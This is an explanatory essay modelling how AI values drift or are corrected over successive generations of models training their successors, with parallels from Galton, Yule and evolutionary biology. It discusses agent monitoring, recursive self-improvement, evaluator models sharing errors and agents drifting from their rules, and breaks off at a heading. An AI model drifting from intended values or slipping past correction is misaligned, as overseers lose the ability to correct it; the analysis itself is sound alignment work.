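# The long-run spread of AI values when each generation corrects errors and adds new ones

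## What happens to values when one AI system trains the next?

Companies that build large AI models use their existing models to help build new ones. An existing model can write training code, run experiments, produce example answers for its successor to learn from and grade the successor's attempts. Every model also has values, in the loose sense of settled tendencies about what to pursue, what to refuse and whose instructions to follow. Developers aim for particular values and usually miss by a little. When a model with slightly wrong values helps train the next one, the new model can inherit some of the error. Training may also correct part of that error and introduce a new one. The long-run question is what values the models will have after ten or fifty such steps.

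### How much of the work AI systems do now

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced an index of research automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI devised. At that level, an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's research work was at one of those two levels.

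None of it reached the top level, full autonomy. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, decide what work was needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

The 26% figure deserves some caution because Claude produced the ratings. According to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026), one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 research tasks, a second worked out how each task had been done, and a third assigned the level. The tasks came from the records of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

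METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the central parts of training without human help, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's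 early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the METR estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the acceleration might hold only for well-specified tasks. Giving a model the right values is not obviously such a task, so a doubling in capability might not double anyone's skill at correcting values.

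Generations are also following each other quickly. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If each helped to train the next, ten generations would take roughly a year at that pace. But nobody outside the company knows which models helped to train which, and the training runs may have overlapped.

In the extreme case, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. The company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached this point and that the outcome was not inevitable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law should set speed limits to prevent fully recursive self-improvement. Today, models help train other models with people involved at every step, and the process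 may or may not eventually run without them.

### Two expectations and one equation

People who think about such chains tend to expect either that errors will accumulate or that they will be corrected. In the first view, each generation inherits its predecessor's errors and adds a few small ones, so after enough generations the values could be almost anything. In the second, each generation repairs some of the errors it inherits, either because a model with nearly right values will try to give its successor better ones or because people keep checking. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, call the first view the Alignment Drift Hypothesis and the second the Basin of Good Deference. A later section weighs the arguments for each.

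The two views differ less in kind than they seem to. A single equation covers both, and they disagree about one number in it.

A *handoff* is one step in which an AI system, with or without people, trains or specifies its successor. The *anchor* is the values that the developers intend, used as a fixed point for measuring departures. A generation's *deviation*, x, is its distance from the anchor along one measured dimension, with a plus or minus sign for the direction. The *gain*, a, is the share of a deviation that survives a handoff, so 0 means full correction and 1 means none. The *correction strength*, k = 1 − a, is the share that the handoff removes.

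Each handoff also adds a new random error, e. The *noise*, sigma, is the standard deviation of those errors, which is to say their typical size. Counting generations by t, the whole model reads:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + e(t)

The successor's deviation is the part of the predecessor's deviation that survived, plus something new. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. "First-order" means that each value depends directly only on the one before it.

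Suppose a developer keeps a fixed set of 100 borderline requests and wants its models to decline 40 of them. Each unit of deviation is ten requests, positive when a model is too cautious and negative when it is too lax. The first generation declines 50, so its deviation is +1.0. The gain is 0.8, and the next three handoffs add errors of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.05.

At the first handoff 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 of the deviation survives. Adding the error of +0.1 gives 0.9, a model that declines 49 requests. At the second, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 survives and the error of −0.2 takes it down to 0.52. At the third, 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416 survives, and +0.05 brings the total to 0.466, or between 44 and 45 requests declined. The same three errors with other gains lead somewhere else:

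| | Gain 0.8 | Gain 1 | Gain 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After the first handoff (error +0.1) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| After the second handoff (error −0.2) | 0.52 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| After the third handoff (error +0.05) | 0.466 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Substituting each step into the next shows where the 0.466 came from:

x(3) = a³ x(0) + a² e(0) + a e(1) + e(2) = 0.512 + 0.064 − 0.16 + 0.05

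After three handoffs, about half of the original fault remains. The error added at the first handoff has shrunk to 64% of its size, the one from the second to 80%, and the one from the third has not shrunk. When the gain is between 0 and 1, the original fault and earlier errors therefore fade gradually, but the chain does not settle at the anchor because every handoff adds a new error. Its deviations settle into a band of fixed width, and the next section derives that width.

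With a gain of 1, errors never fade, so the deviation is the starting fault plus the sum of every error since. This is called a random walk. The chain with gain 1 ended at 0.95, slightly nearer the anchor than it began, but only by chance. Gains can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Above 1, each successor exaggerates the deviation it inherited, so deviations grow even without new errors. Below 0, the correction overshoots, so an overcautious model produces a lax one.

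So the first expectation amounts to a gain at or very near 1, and the second to a gain clearly below 1.

### Matching the predecessor and matching the anchor

The gain is always measured relative to the anchor. This is easy to forget because the most convenient way to test a new model is to compare it with the old one.

Suppose a team trains a successor to behave just as its predecessor did. Let v(t) be the position of generation t on the scale and v* the position of the anchor, so that x(t) = v(t) − v*. Faithful matching means v(t+1) = v(t) + e(t). Subtracting v* from both sides gives x(t+1) = x(t) + e(t), which is the model with a gain of exactly 1. Better matching makes the errors smaller but doesn't change the gain. Even with no error at all, a deviation of 1.0 stays at 1.0 for as long as the copying continues.

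A carpenter who cuts twenty boards to one length, using each new board as the pattern for the next, passes every cutting error on to all the later boards. A carpenter who marks each board from the same measuring stick may make errors of the same size, but they don't carry over to later boards. In the model's terms, the first method has a gain of 1 and the second a gain of 0, though both can have the same noise. If two successive AI models agree on 99% of test questions, that is good evidence of low noise but no evidence about the gain.

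The effect of a correction also depends on what the draft is compared with. Suppose the anchor is at 0, the predecessor is at 0.5, and a draft of its successor is at 0.7, so the handoff has added 0.2. If a team compares the draft with the predecessor and closes half the gap, the draft moves to 0.6, which halves the new error but leaves the inherited 0.5 untouched. If the team instead closes half the gap to the anchor, the draft moves to 0.35, which halves both the new and the inherited error. Either procedure could be described as having "corrected half of the drift", so that description alone doesn't show whether the chain has a gain of 1, as in the first case, or 0.5, as in the second.

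An outside reference has to come from somewhere. Fresh human judgements can supply it, and so can a test that people wrote before the chain began or a written statement of the intended values. The written statement is less straightforward than it looks if the predecessor is also the one that interprets it. Suppose a model with deviation x misreads the text in the direction of its own fault, and takes the target to lie at r x instead of at 0. It then trains its successor to move a fraction p of the way from x towards that misread target. What survives is

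x − p (x − r x) = [1 − p (1 − r)] x

If the predecessor measures its own deviation correctly (r = 0), p = 0.5 gives a gain of 0.5, so half the deviation is removed. With r = 0.8, the same effort gives a gain of 0.9 and removes only a tenth. If the predecessor detects none of its deviation (r = 1), the gain is 1 whatever the value of p.

Anthropic's automation scale bears on values only indirectly. At the "leads" level, a person still writes the high-level prompt and supervises the result, and can bring in an outside reference. Under full autonomy, the only outside reference would be whatever people had fixed beforehand. But the share of tasks that Claude leads does not measure the gain, because an AI system that scores its successor on a sound, human-made test may correct a great deal of error, while a human team that simply copies last year's model corrects none.

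The monitoring of AI agents at work gives an idea of how little of the checking people can do themselves at large scale. Mint reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that its after-the-fact monitoring flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 to people. These checks cover what the agents do on the company's systems, so they don't show how Anthropic sets the values of a new model.

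### What the model takes for granted

The equation is simple because it assumes that deviation can be measured on a single scale and that the anchor stays fixed. Counting refusals gives such a scale for the 100 borderline requests, but two models can each decline 40 of them with hardly any overlap, and the count would put both exactly on the anchor. Values have many dimensions, and a chain may hold steady on the measured one while it drifts on another. If the developers change their minds about what they want, the anchor moves, and the deviation changes even without a handoff.

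The gain and the noise are assumed to be the same at every handoff and at every distance from the anchor. Anthropic's figures give a reason to doubt this. AI led under 1% of the research in February and 26% in August, so the process changed substantially, and nobody has shown that its gain stayed the same. Correction might also weaken as values move away from the anchor, since a model far from it may no longer detect the error or try to correct it.

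Finally, we assume that the errors are independent of one another and average zero. Successive models often share training data, code and graders, so a flaw in any of these could produce similar errors several times in a row. If a shared grader favours caution, every handoff pushes towards caution, and the errors no longer cancel. The constant part of the error is the *bias*, b, which is zero in the equation above. The next section keeps all of these assumptions. Later sections relax the zero average and the independence first, then the constant gain.

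## Why does the spread settle, and how wide is it?

Suppose a thousand developers begin with identical models exactly on the anchor, and all use the same training process from then on. On the test of 100 borderline requests, their gain is 0.8 and their noise is 3 requests. Each developer's random errors are different, so the models drift apart. The standard deviation of their refusal counts is 3 requests after the first handoff, 3.84 after the second, 4.29 after the third and 4.72 after the fifth. It continues to approach 5 but never exceeds it.

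A real developer has only one chain. The other 999 are imaginary and show how far the real one may have strayed by a given generation. The limit of 5 also describes a single chain over a very long time, because its deviations across thousands of generations would have the same spread.

### Noise in, correction out

The *variance*, V, is the square of the standard deviation. It is easier to work with because the variances of independent quantities add up. Shrinking every deviation to a share a of its size multiplies the variance by a². The new errors then add sigma², so:

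V(t+1) = a² V(t) + sigma²

In the example, the first handoff gives 0.64 × 0 + 9 = 9, the second gives 0.64 × 9 + 9 = 14.76, and the third gives 0.64 × 14.76 + 9 = 18.45. The spreads above are the square roots of these numbers.

The variance stops changing when the handoff returns the same V that went in, which means V = a² V + sigma². Solving for V gives sigma² / (1 − a²), and the square root of that is the stationary spread:

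s = sigma / sqrt(1 − a²)

For a gain of 0.8 and noise of 3 requests, this is 3 / 0.6 = 5 requests.

The spread settles because each handoff adds the same amount of variance, sigma², while the correction removes more when the chains are farther apart. It removes (1 − a²)V, a fixed share of the current variance V. When the chains are close together, the noise adds more than the correction removes, so the spread grows. In the example, the two balance at a variance of 25, where the correction removes 36% of 25, or 9, and the noise adds 9. If the thousand models had started with a spread of 10 requests, a variance of 100, the first handoff would have removed 36 and added 9, and the spread would have fallen to 8.5. The spread therefore approaches the same width whether it starts narrower or wider. With a gain of 1, the correction removes nothing, so the spread never settles.

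Because variances add, independent spreads combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. If correction reduces a spread of 5 to 4 and noise adds an independent spread of 3, the combined spread is 5 again, since 4² + 3² = 5².

The derivation requires the errors to be independent of the existing deviation, but they do not have to follow a bell curve. If errors tended to push a model further in the direction it already leaned, their variance would no longer simply add to the existing variance, and the band would be wider.

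### How wide is the band?

The table gives the stationary spread as a multiple of the noise. It also gives the relaxation time, −1 / ln a, which is the number of handoffs a deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

| Gain | Stationary spread ÷ noise | Relaxation time (handoffs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | 19.5 |
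| 0.99 | 7.09 | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 | 999.5 |

Even full correction cannot bring the spread below the noise, because no later handoff has yet had a chance to correct the newest error. Removing half of each deviation already brings the spread to about 15% above that minimum. Most of the danger is at the weak-correction end of the table, where nearly equal gains produce very different spreads. A process that removes 5% of the deviation at each handoff has a long-run spread of 3.2 times the noise, and one that removes 1% has a spread more than twice as wide as that.

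A simple approximation describes this end of the table. Since 1 − a² = (1 − a)(1 + a), and the second factor is close to 2 when a is close to 1, the spread is roughly

s ≈ sigma / sqrt(2(1 − a)) = sigma / sqrt(2k)

where k is the correction strength. The approximation gives 7.07 instead of 7.09 for a gain of 0.99 and 2.24 instead of 2.29 for 0.9, but at 0.5 it is 13% too low. The evolutionary biologist Joe Felsenstein reaches both the exact and the approximate formula by the same route, as Felsenstein (2016), in *Optimum selection and OU processes*, the slides of a university course. The square root means that the correction must become a hundred times weaker before the spread grows tenfold. Between gains of 0.9 and 0.999, k falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and the spread rises from 2.29 to 22.4 times the noise.

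A random walk that starts on the anchor has a spread of sigma × sqrt(n) after n handoffs. Setting this equal to s gives n = 1 / (1 − a²), so a corrected chain ends up as wide as a random walk of about five handoffs for a gain of 0.9, fifty for 0.99 and five hundred for 0.999. The chain would have the same spread if only its latest n errors counted, each at full size.

### How soon does the limit matter?

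Fifty handoffs is a long time if the question concerns the next ten models. The recursion also gives the variance at any earlier generation:

V(t) = a^(2t) V(0) + sigma² (1 − a^(2t)) / (1 − a²)

The first term is what remains of any initial spread, and the second is the variance accumulated from new errors. For a random walk, the second term is t × sigma². The next table gives the spread as a multiple of the noise when every chain starts on the anchor.

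| Gain | After 10 handoffs | After 50 handoffs | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 3.02 | 5.64 | 7.09 |
| 0.999 | 3.15 | 6.90 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 7.07 | no limit |

After ten handoffs, a chain with a gain of 0.99 has a spread only 4% smaller than that of a random walk, although only the first spread has a limit. Over those ten generations, whether a limit exists hardly matters, and the amount of noise matters far more than the difference between a gain of 0.99 and a gain of 1. A gain of 0.8, however, nearly halves the spread over the same ten handoffs.

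The limit of 7.09 for a gain of 0.99 describes what the present process would eventually produce, but it is also a poor forecast of what will happen. The chain needs about 150 handoffs to build up 95% of its long-run variance. That would take 15 years at roughly ten generations a year, the pace inferred from Anthropic's unreleased models. The gain is unlikely to stay at 0.99 for that many handoffs, because AI is taking over more of the work so quickly.

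An initial fault fades on the same schedule. If the first model declines ten requests too many, on average about one of those extra refusals remains after ten handoffs with a gain of 0.8, and about nine remain with a gain of 0.99. The formula for V(t) leaves out this known starting fault because it shifts all the chains by the same amount and doesn't change the spread among them.

### Corrections that overshoot

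The gain a enters the formula for the spread only as a², so a gain of −0.8 gives the same width as a gain of +0.8. With the negative gain, however, the error changes direction each generation. A model that declines ten requests too many leads to a successor that declines eight too few, and then to one that declines six or seven too many. A developer could produce this pattern by overcorrecting in response to complaints about overcautious models.

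A gain of −0.8 means a correction strength of 1.8, so the developer has tried to remove 180% of the deviation. The spread is smallest at a correction strength of 1, and overshooting widens it as much as falling short by the same amount. Beyond a strength of 2, the gain is below −1 and each swing is larger than the last. The band therefore exists only for gains between −1 and 1.

### Galton's sweet peas

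The formula is older than the statistics of time series. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who studied heredity by measuring large populations, wanted to know why traits such as height keep the same spread from one generation to the next. Children of the same parents differ from one another, and this alone would make each generation more varied than the last.

*Typical Laws of Heredity*, a lecture Galton gave in February 1877, describes an experiment with sweet peas. He chose them because they do not cross-fertilise, so each seed has a single parent. He weighed thousands of seeds and made up sets of seven packets. Each packet held ten seeds of the same weight, and the packets in a set ranged from very heavy seeds to very light ones. Friends across the United Kingdom planted the sets. Two crops failed, but he obtained the more or less complete produce of seven sets, which had contained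 490 parent seeds in total.

The offspring of heavy and light seeds differed from the average in the same direction as their parents, but by less. Galton called this reversion, and found that the average offspring kept a constant proportion of its parent's deviation. He called the scatter among the offspring of equal parents family variability, and was astonished to find that it was the same for small seeds as for big ones. In the terms used here, he had evidence that the gain and the noise were both constant. He admitted that he could not see how to solve the problem if the noise had varied with the size of the seed.

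Galton's appendix gives the formula for the population's stationary spread c as c² = v² / (1 − r²), where r is the proportion that survives reversion and v is family variability. In his worked example, r = 4/5 and v = 6, so c = 10. This is the refusal example with twice the noise. He also built an apparatus in which pellets ran down converging chutes towards the middle and then scattered through obstacles. The heap at the bottom had the same shape as the heap at the top. Galton compared reversion to a spring that pulls back harder the more it is stretched, until the pull exactly balances the dispersion.

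People have two parents, and averaging the parents' heights halves the variance before any regression takes place, if people choose partners without regard to height. In Galton's chart *Rate of Regression in Hereditary Stature*, the children's average deviation in height is two thirds of the deviation of this parental average, the "mid-parent". The recursion becomes V(t+1) = (2/3)² V(t) / 2 + v², and the population settles at a spread only 1.13 times v, the scatter within families. Most of the variation in height is then new in each generation.

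Galton could also reason backwards, from a stable spread to regression. In *Natural Inheritance* he held that regression by a constant fraction was to be expected in any case, and he connected it with the constancy of large populations over the generations. For a single parent, the formula rearranges to a² = 1 − sigma² / s², so a population with a stable spread and any family scatter must have a gain below 1. This argument depends on knowing that the spread is stable. There were many generations of plants and people to look at, but AI developers have only a few models, each from a changed process.

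Historians disagree about what Galton thought caused the regression. According to the usual account, he stopped attributing it to inheritance in 1885 and began to explain it as a statistical property of populations. Krashniak and Lamm (2021) argue against that account in *Francis Galton's regression towards mediocrity and the stability of types*. The equation can't settle the cause, because it describes only how much of a deviation survives. The cause matters for a forecast because a gain of 0.8 that comes from people checking each model will last only as long as people keep checking.

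### Yule's pendulum

Galton compared parents with offspring across a population. In *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series* (1927), a paper on sunspots, the British statistician Udny Yule applied a related idea to a single series observed over time. He first imagined an observer carelessly recording a pendulum's position, which makes each reading a little off but leaves the swing unchanged. He contrasted this with boys pelting the pendulum with peas. Each pea changes the motion, so it affects all the motion that follows.

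Yule called the first kind of error a superposed fluctuation and the second a disturbance. The errors e in the handoff model are disturbances, since a successor that comes out too cautious passes part of that excess on to the next generation. A test that overstates a successor's caution is a superposed fluctuation, because it affects only that measurement. Yule also noted that superposed fluctuations make a forecast several years ahead no worse than one a single year ahead, whereas disturbances make forecasts rapidly worse the further ahead they look.

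For the yearly sunspot numbers from 1749 to 1924, he predicted each year from the two years before it:

u(x) = 1.34 u(x−1) − 0.66 u(x−2) + 13.9 + disturbance

This equation uses the values from the previous two years, so it describes a second-order process, which can swing in cycles, unlike a first-order process with a positive gain. In both, the series varies much more than the disturbances that drive it. Yule's sunspot numbers had a standard deviation of 34.66 and his disturbances had one of 15.41, a ratio of 2.2. A first-order chain would need a gain of about 0.9 to have the same ratio.

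The disturbances varied in size. Their standard deviation was 17.8 from 1751 to 1792, 7.3 over the next 42 years and 17.9 over the 41 years after that. Galton was fortunate that the noise in his peas was constant. If the noise of a chain changes, the recursion still holds with the current sigma² at each step, but V rises and falls with the noise after a delay instead of settling at one value.

### A pull that never stops

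Physicists met the same balance in continuous time when they studied Brownian motion, the irregular movement of a small particle suspended in a fluid as molecules hit it. In the theory that Einstein and Smoluchowski developed in 1905 and 1906, the particle has no inertia and its position follows a random walk. Leonard Ornstein worked on refining the physics from the late 1910s, and George Uhlenbeck later joined him, according to *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion* (2020).

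Uhlenbeck and Ornstein (1930), in *On the Theory of the Brownian Motion*, gave the particle a mass and followed its velocity. Friction slows it in proportion to its speed while the collisions keep changing its speed at random. They showed that a starting velocity u0 shrinks to u0 exp(−βt) after a time t, where β is the friction divided by the mass, and that the actual velocity scatters around this value in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The resulting *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process* is the continuous version of the handoff model:

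dx = −α x dt + η dW

Over a short time dt, the deviation x loses a small share α dt of itself and receives a random push. The term dW stands for the steps of a continuous random walk, and η sets their size. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*, a deviation x has shrunk to an average of x e^(−αt) after a time t, with a variance of s² (1 − e^(−2αt)) around that average. (The encyclopedia writes σ for the stationary spread, which is s here.) If one handoff takes one unit of time, the translation is:

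a = e^(−α), or α = −ln a

sigma² = s² (1 − e^(−2α)) = s² (1 − a²)

η² = 2 α s²

The second line is the stationary formula again. Readings of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process taken once per unit of time follow the handoff equation exactly, with normally distributed errors.

In the refusal example, a gain of 0.8 corresponds to α = 0.223, and noise of 3 requests corresponds to η = 3.34. Both are a little larger than their counterparts in the handoff model, which are 0.2 for correction strength and 3 for noise. α is larger because a continuous pull acts on the remaining deviation, which shrinks during the interval, so removing 20% by the end takes a rate above 0.2. η is larger because the pull also removes part of the noise before the interval ends. The relaxation time is 1/α, or 4.5 handoffs, as in the first table. A negative gain, where a developer corrects in one large step and overshoots the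 target, has no continuous counterpart because e^(−α) is always positive. A continuous pull weakens to zero as the value reaches the target, so the pull cannot carry the value past it.

Handoffs between AI models are separate events, so the original equation describes them more naturally than the continuous version does. The continuous version is useful when the intervals between handoffs are unequal, since doubling an interval squares the gain. It is also useful for the timing of rare excursions, which a later section covers.

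The stationary formula does not capture effects that accumulate over time. The particle's velocity stays in a band of fixed width, but its position is the running total of its velocities, so over long times it wanders like a random walk. Some side effects of a chain of models could add up in the same way. If every generation leaves slanted documents in a shared archive and nobody removes them, the archive's net slant is a running total of the models' deviations, and it can grow without limit even when the models themselves stay within their band.

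### Selection as a source of correction

Evolutionary biologists use the model for the average trait of a population, such as its average tooth size. In *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, Lande (1976) studied the combined effect of natural selection, which moves the average towards the nearest value at which the population is well adapted, and random drift, which pushes it either way because chance affects which individuals reproduce. The spread in Lande's work describes where one population's average might have ended up, rather than individuals alive at the same time, as in Galton's. This is closer to the situation of a developer with one chain.

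The biological version also shows where a gain can come from. Suppose fitness falls off in a bell curve around the best value p. Felsenstein gives the change in the population average m over one generation as

m′ − m = [V_A / (V_s + V_P)] (p − m)

where V_P is the variance of the trait among individuals, V_A is the part of it that offspring inherit, and V_s measures the width of the fitness curve. The fraction in brackets is the correction strength k. With V_P = 1, V_A = 0.5 and V_s = 20, for instance, it is 0.024, which means a gain of 0.976 and a long-run spread of 4.6 times the noise.

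Narrowing the fitness curve raises the correction strength, but only up to V_A / V_P. If none of the variation is heritable, V_A is zero and even severe selection corrects nothing. Similarly, a developer who trains several draft models and keeps the one nearest the anchor achieves almost nothing if the drafts all share the predecessor's fault and hardly differ from one another.

Selection does not always lead to the best-adapted value either. Lande considered a trait, such as size, that helps individuals beat their own kind in contests for mates or food. Larger individuals win, so the average rises past the size that would suit the population best, and correction then keeps it there.

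Thomas Hansen extended the approach in 1997 by fitting Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes with several optima to groups of related species. The model is a standard tool for traits under stabilising selection (selection towards a fixed best value), though LibreTexts' *Non-Brownian evolution under stabilizing selection* cautions that many other models would also fit that description. When there are several optima, the stationary spread around one of them lasts only while the population stays near it. Lande's *Expected time for random genetic drift of a population between stable phenotypic states* (1985) found that a population under appreciable selection is likely to stay near its original optimum for a very long time, but drift can eventually carry it to another.

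### One neglected dimension among many

The results so far are for a single scale, but values have many dimensions. If the dimensions don't affect one another, each has its own gain, noise and stationary variance. The total variance, which is the average squared distance from the anchor, is the sum of these variances.

Suppose a developer corrects 99 of 100 equally noisy dimensions well, with a gain of 0.5, and almost overlooks the last, which has a gain of 0.999. Each of the 99 has a long-run variance of 1.33 sigma², so together they contribute 132 sigma². The neglected dimension alone contributes 500 sigma², 79% of the total. Averaging the gains would hide this, because 100 dimensions with the average gain of 0.505 would have a total variance of only 134 sigma², less than a quarter of the true figure.

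The neglected dimension takes a long time to dominate the total variance. It accounts for 7% after ten handoffs from the anchor, 27% after fifty, and half only after about 153. An audit of the first ten generations could measure the total distance from the anchor quite accurately and still find that the chain seemed to have settled.

When dimensions affect one another, the spread of their total can also mislead, because it can settle while the spread of each dimension keeps growing. Suppose half of the borderline requests are medical and half are legal, and the number of refusals in each half picks up an independent error of size sigma at every handoff. The developer corrects only the total number of refusals, with a gain of 0.5, so the total settles at a spread of 1.63 sigma. Nobody corrects the difference between the two halves, so it follows a random walk. As a result, the number of medical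 refusals has a spread of 2.4 sigma after ten handoffs and 5.1 sigma after fifty. By then a model might refuse far too many medical questions and far too few legal ones while its total stays close to the intended 40.

Felsenstein says the biological equivalent has received too little attention. If selection acts on one trait and biologists observe another that is genetically correlated with it, the observed trait behaves like a mixture of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and a random walk. In the general form of the model, a matrix replaces the gain, and the long-run spread depends most on the combination of dimensions that the process corrects least, which may not be one that any test measures.

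## What if the errors have a direction or repeat?

The stationary spread lies evenly around the anchor only because the errors average zero and are independent of one another. If a developer uses the same grader for every generation and it favours caution, neither condition holds.

### How a small push builds up

Writing the constant bias b separately from the random error gives

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b + e(t)

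where e(t) still averages zero. Take a gain of 0.8, noise of 3 requests, a bias of one extra refusal and a first model exactly on the anchor. The second model is on average 1 request too cautious. At the next handoff 0.8 of that survives and the bias adds another 1, which makes 1.8. The averages after that are 2.44, 2.95 and 3.36. The increase stops when the correction removes as much as the bias adds. The average deviation M then satisfies M = a M + b, so

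M = b / (1 − a) = b / k

This is the long-run *offset*. In the example it is 5 requests, so the models decline 45 of the 100 borderline requests on average instead of 40. The spread around that average is still 5 requests, because a constant bias shifts all thousand imaginary chains by the same amount.

The last column of the table gives the bias, as a share of the noise, that makes the offset as large as the spread.

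| Gain | Offset ÷ bias | Spread ÷ noise | Bias that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 | 58% of the noise |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.29 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.09 | 7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22.4 | 2% |

Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the offset by ten but the spread by only about three, because the offset is proportional to 1/k and the spread is roughly proportional to 1/sqrt(k). When correction is weak, a small bias can therefore matter more than much larger noise.

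The effect takes a long time to appear. With a gain of 0.99, noise of 3 requests and a bias of 0.3, the offset after ten handoffs is 2.9 requests, much smaller than the spread of 9.1. After fifty handoffs, the offset is 11.8 and the spread is 16.9. In the long run, the offset is 30 and the spread is 21. An error of 0.3 would be very hard to notice at any single handoff, yet it eventually produces models that decline about 70 requests instead of 40. With a gain of 1, the average keeps shifting by b at every handoff.

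One advantage of overshooting is a smaller offset. Gains of 0.8 and −0.8 give the same spread, but at −0.8 the offset is b / 1.8, about half the bias, because each correction reverses the push from the previous handoff.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, apply a continuous version of the model to AI agents at work. Their drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines how far an agent falls short of its rules with how far its recent mix of actions has moved from that of a rule-abiding reference session. In the notation used earlier for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, their law is

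dD = (g − α D) dt + η dW

where g is the rate at which the agent drifts and α the rate at which enforcement pulls it back. (They write α and γ for these two rates.) The score settles around an average of g/α, with a variance of η² / (2α). This average is the continuous counterpart of b/k.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' design rule is that recovery should be faster than drift, which keeps the average score below 1. This is a weak requirement, because 1 is the worst possible score and a recovery rate of twice the drift rate still leaves an average of 0.5. A positive average also doesn't necessarily indicate a bias in one direction. The score counts every departure as positive, so an agent that erred equally often towards caution and laxity would also have a positive average. The law is also untested in this paper, since they took it from earlier work and didn't estimate its parameters in any of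 their experiments.

### Correcting towards the wrong place

Because the offset is b/k, stronger correction reduces it when the bias comes from something other than the correction itself, such as slanted training data. Stronger correction doesn't help if the evaluator is wrong about where the anchor is.

Suppose the evaluator, which may be a person, a test or another model, places the anchor at m instead of 0. Each handoff then removes a share k of the distance to that false anchor:

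x(t+1) = x(t) − k (x(t) − m) + e(t) = a x(t) + k m + e(t)

The bias is k m, so the offset is k m / k = m. The correction strength cancels out.

If a grader treats 46 refusals as ideal when the developers want 40, m is 6 requests. A correction strength of 0.2 moves the average by 1.2 requests at the first handoff and by a total of 5.4 after ten. A strength of 0.5 moves it by 5.6 after only four, and full correction moves it by 6 at once. All three chains end at 46, and stronger correction only gets them there sooner. If training also adds its own bias b, the total offset is b/k + m, and stronger correction shrinks only b/k.

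The developers may never notice. If they measure the finished models with the same grader, they obtain x − m, which averages zero in the long run. A second reference reveals the fault only if its own error is different. (An evaluator error that varies randomly from one handoff to the next does not shift the average but adds noise, which the next section covers.)

A predecessor that evaluates its successor can make the problem worse. The first section considered a model with deviation x that takes the target to lie at r x. If it also adds a constant error and takes the target to lie at r x + m, moving the successor a fraction p of the way there gives

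x(t+1) = [1 − p (1 − r)] x(t) + p m + e(t)

and an offset of m / (1 − r). With r = 0.8, a constant error of 2 requests becomes an offset of 10. Each generation shifts the target further because it misreads the target partly in line with its own accumulated fault. Raising p makes no difference to where this ends.

There is some evidence that AI evaluators share errors in this way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

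The researchers then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a shared mistake counted as a correct answer. They underrated more accurate models. In a chain, the predecessor would often judge a successor better than itself, and it would mark the successor wrong wherever only the successor was right. The questions had known answers, so the experiment doesn't measure m for values, but the same thing would happen if a predecessor's judgements served as the key to what is right.

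Adding judges from other companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors were equally large, averaging their forecasts would reduce the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Averaging would not reduce a constant error that all three share.

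### Errors that repeat

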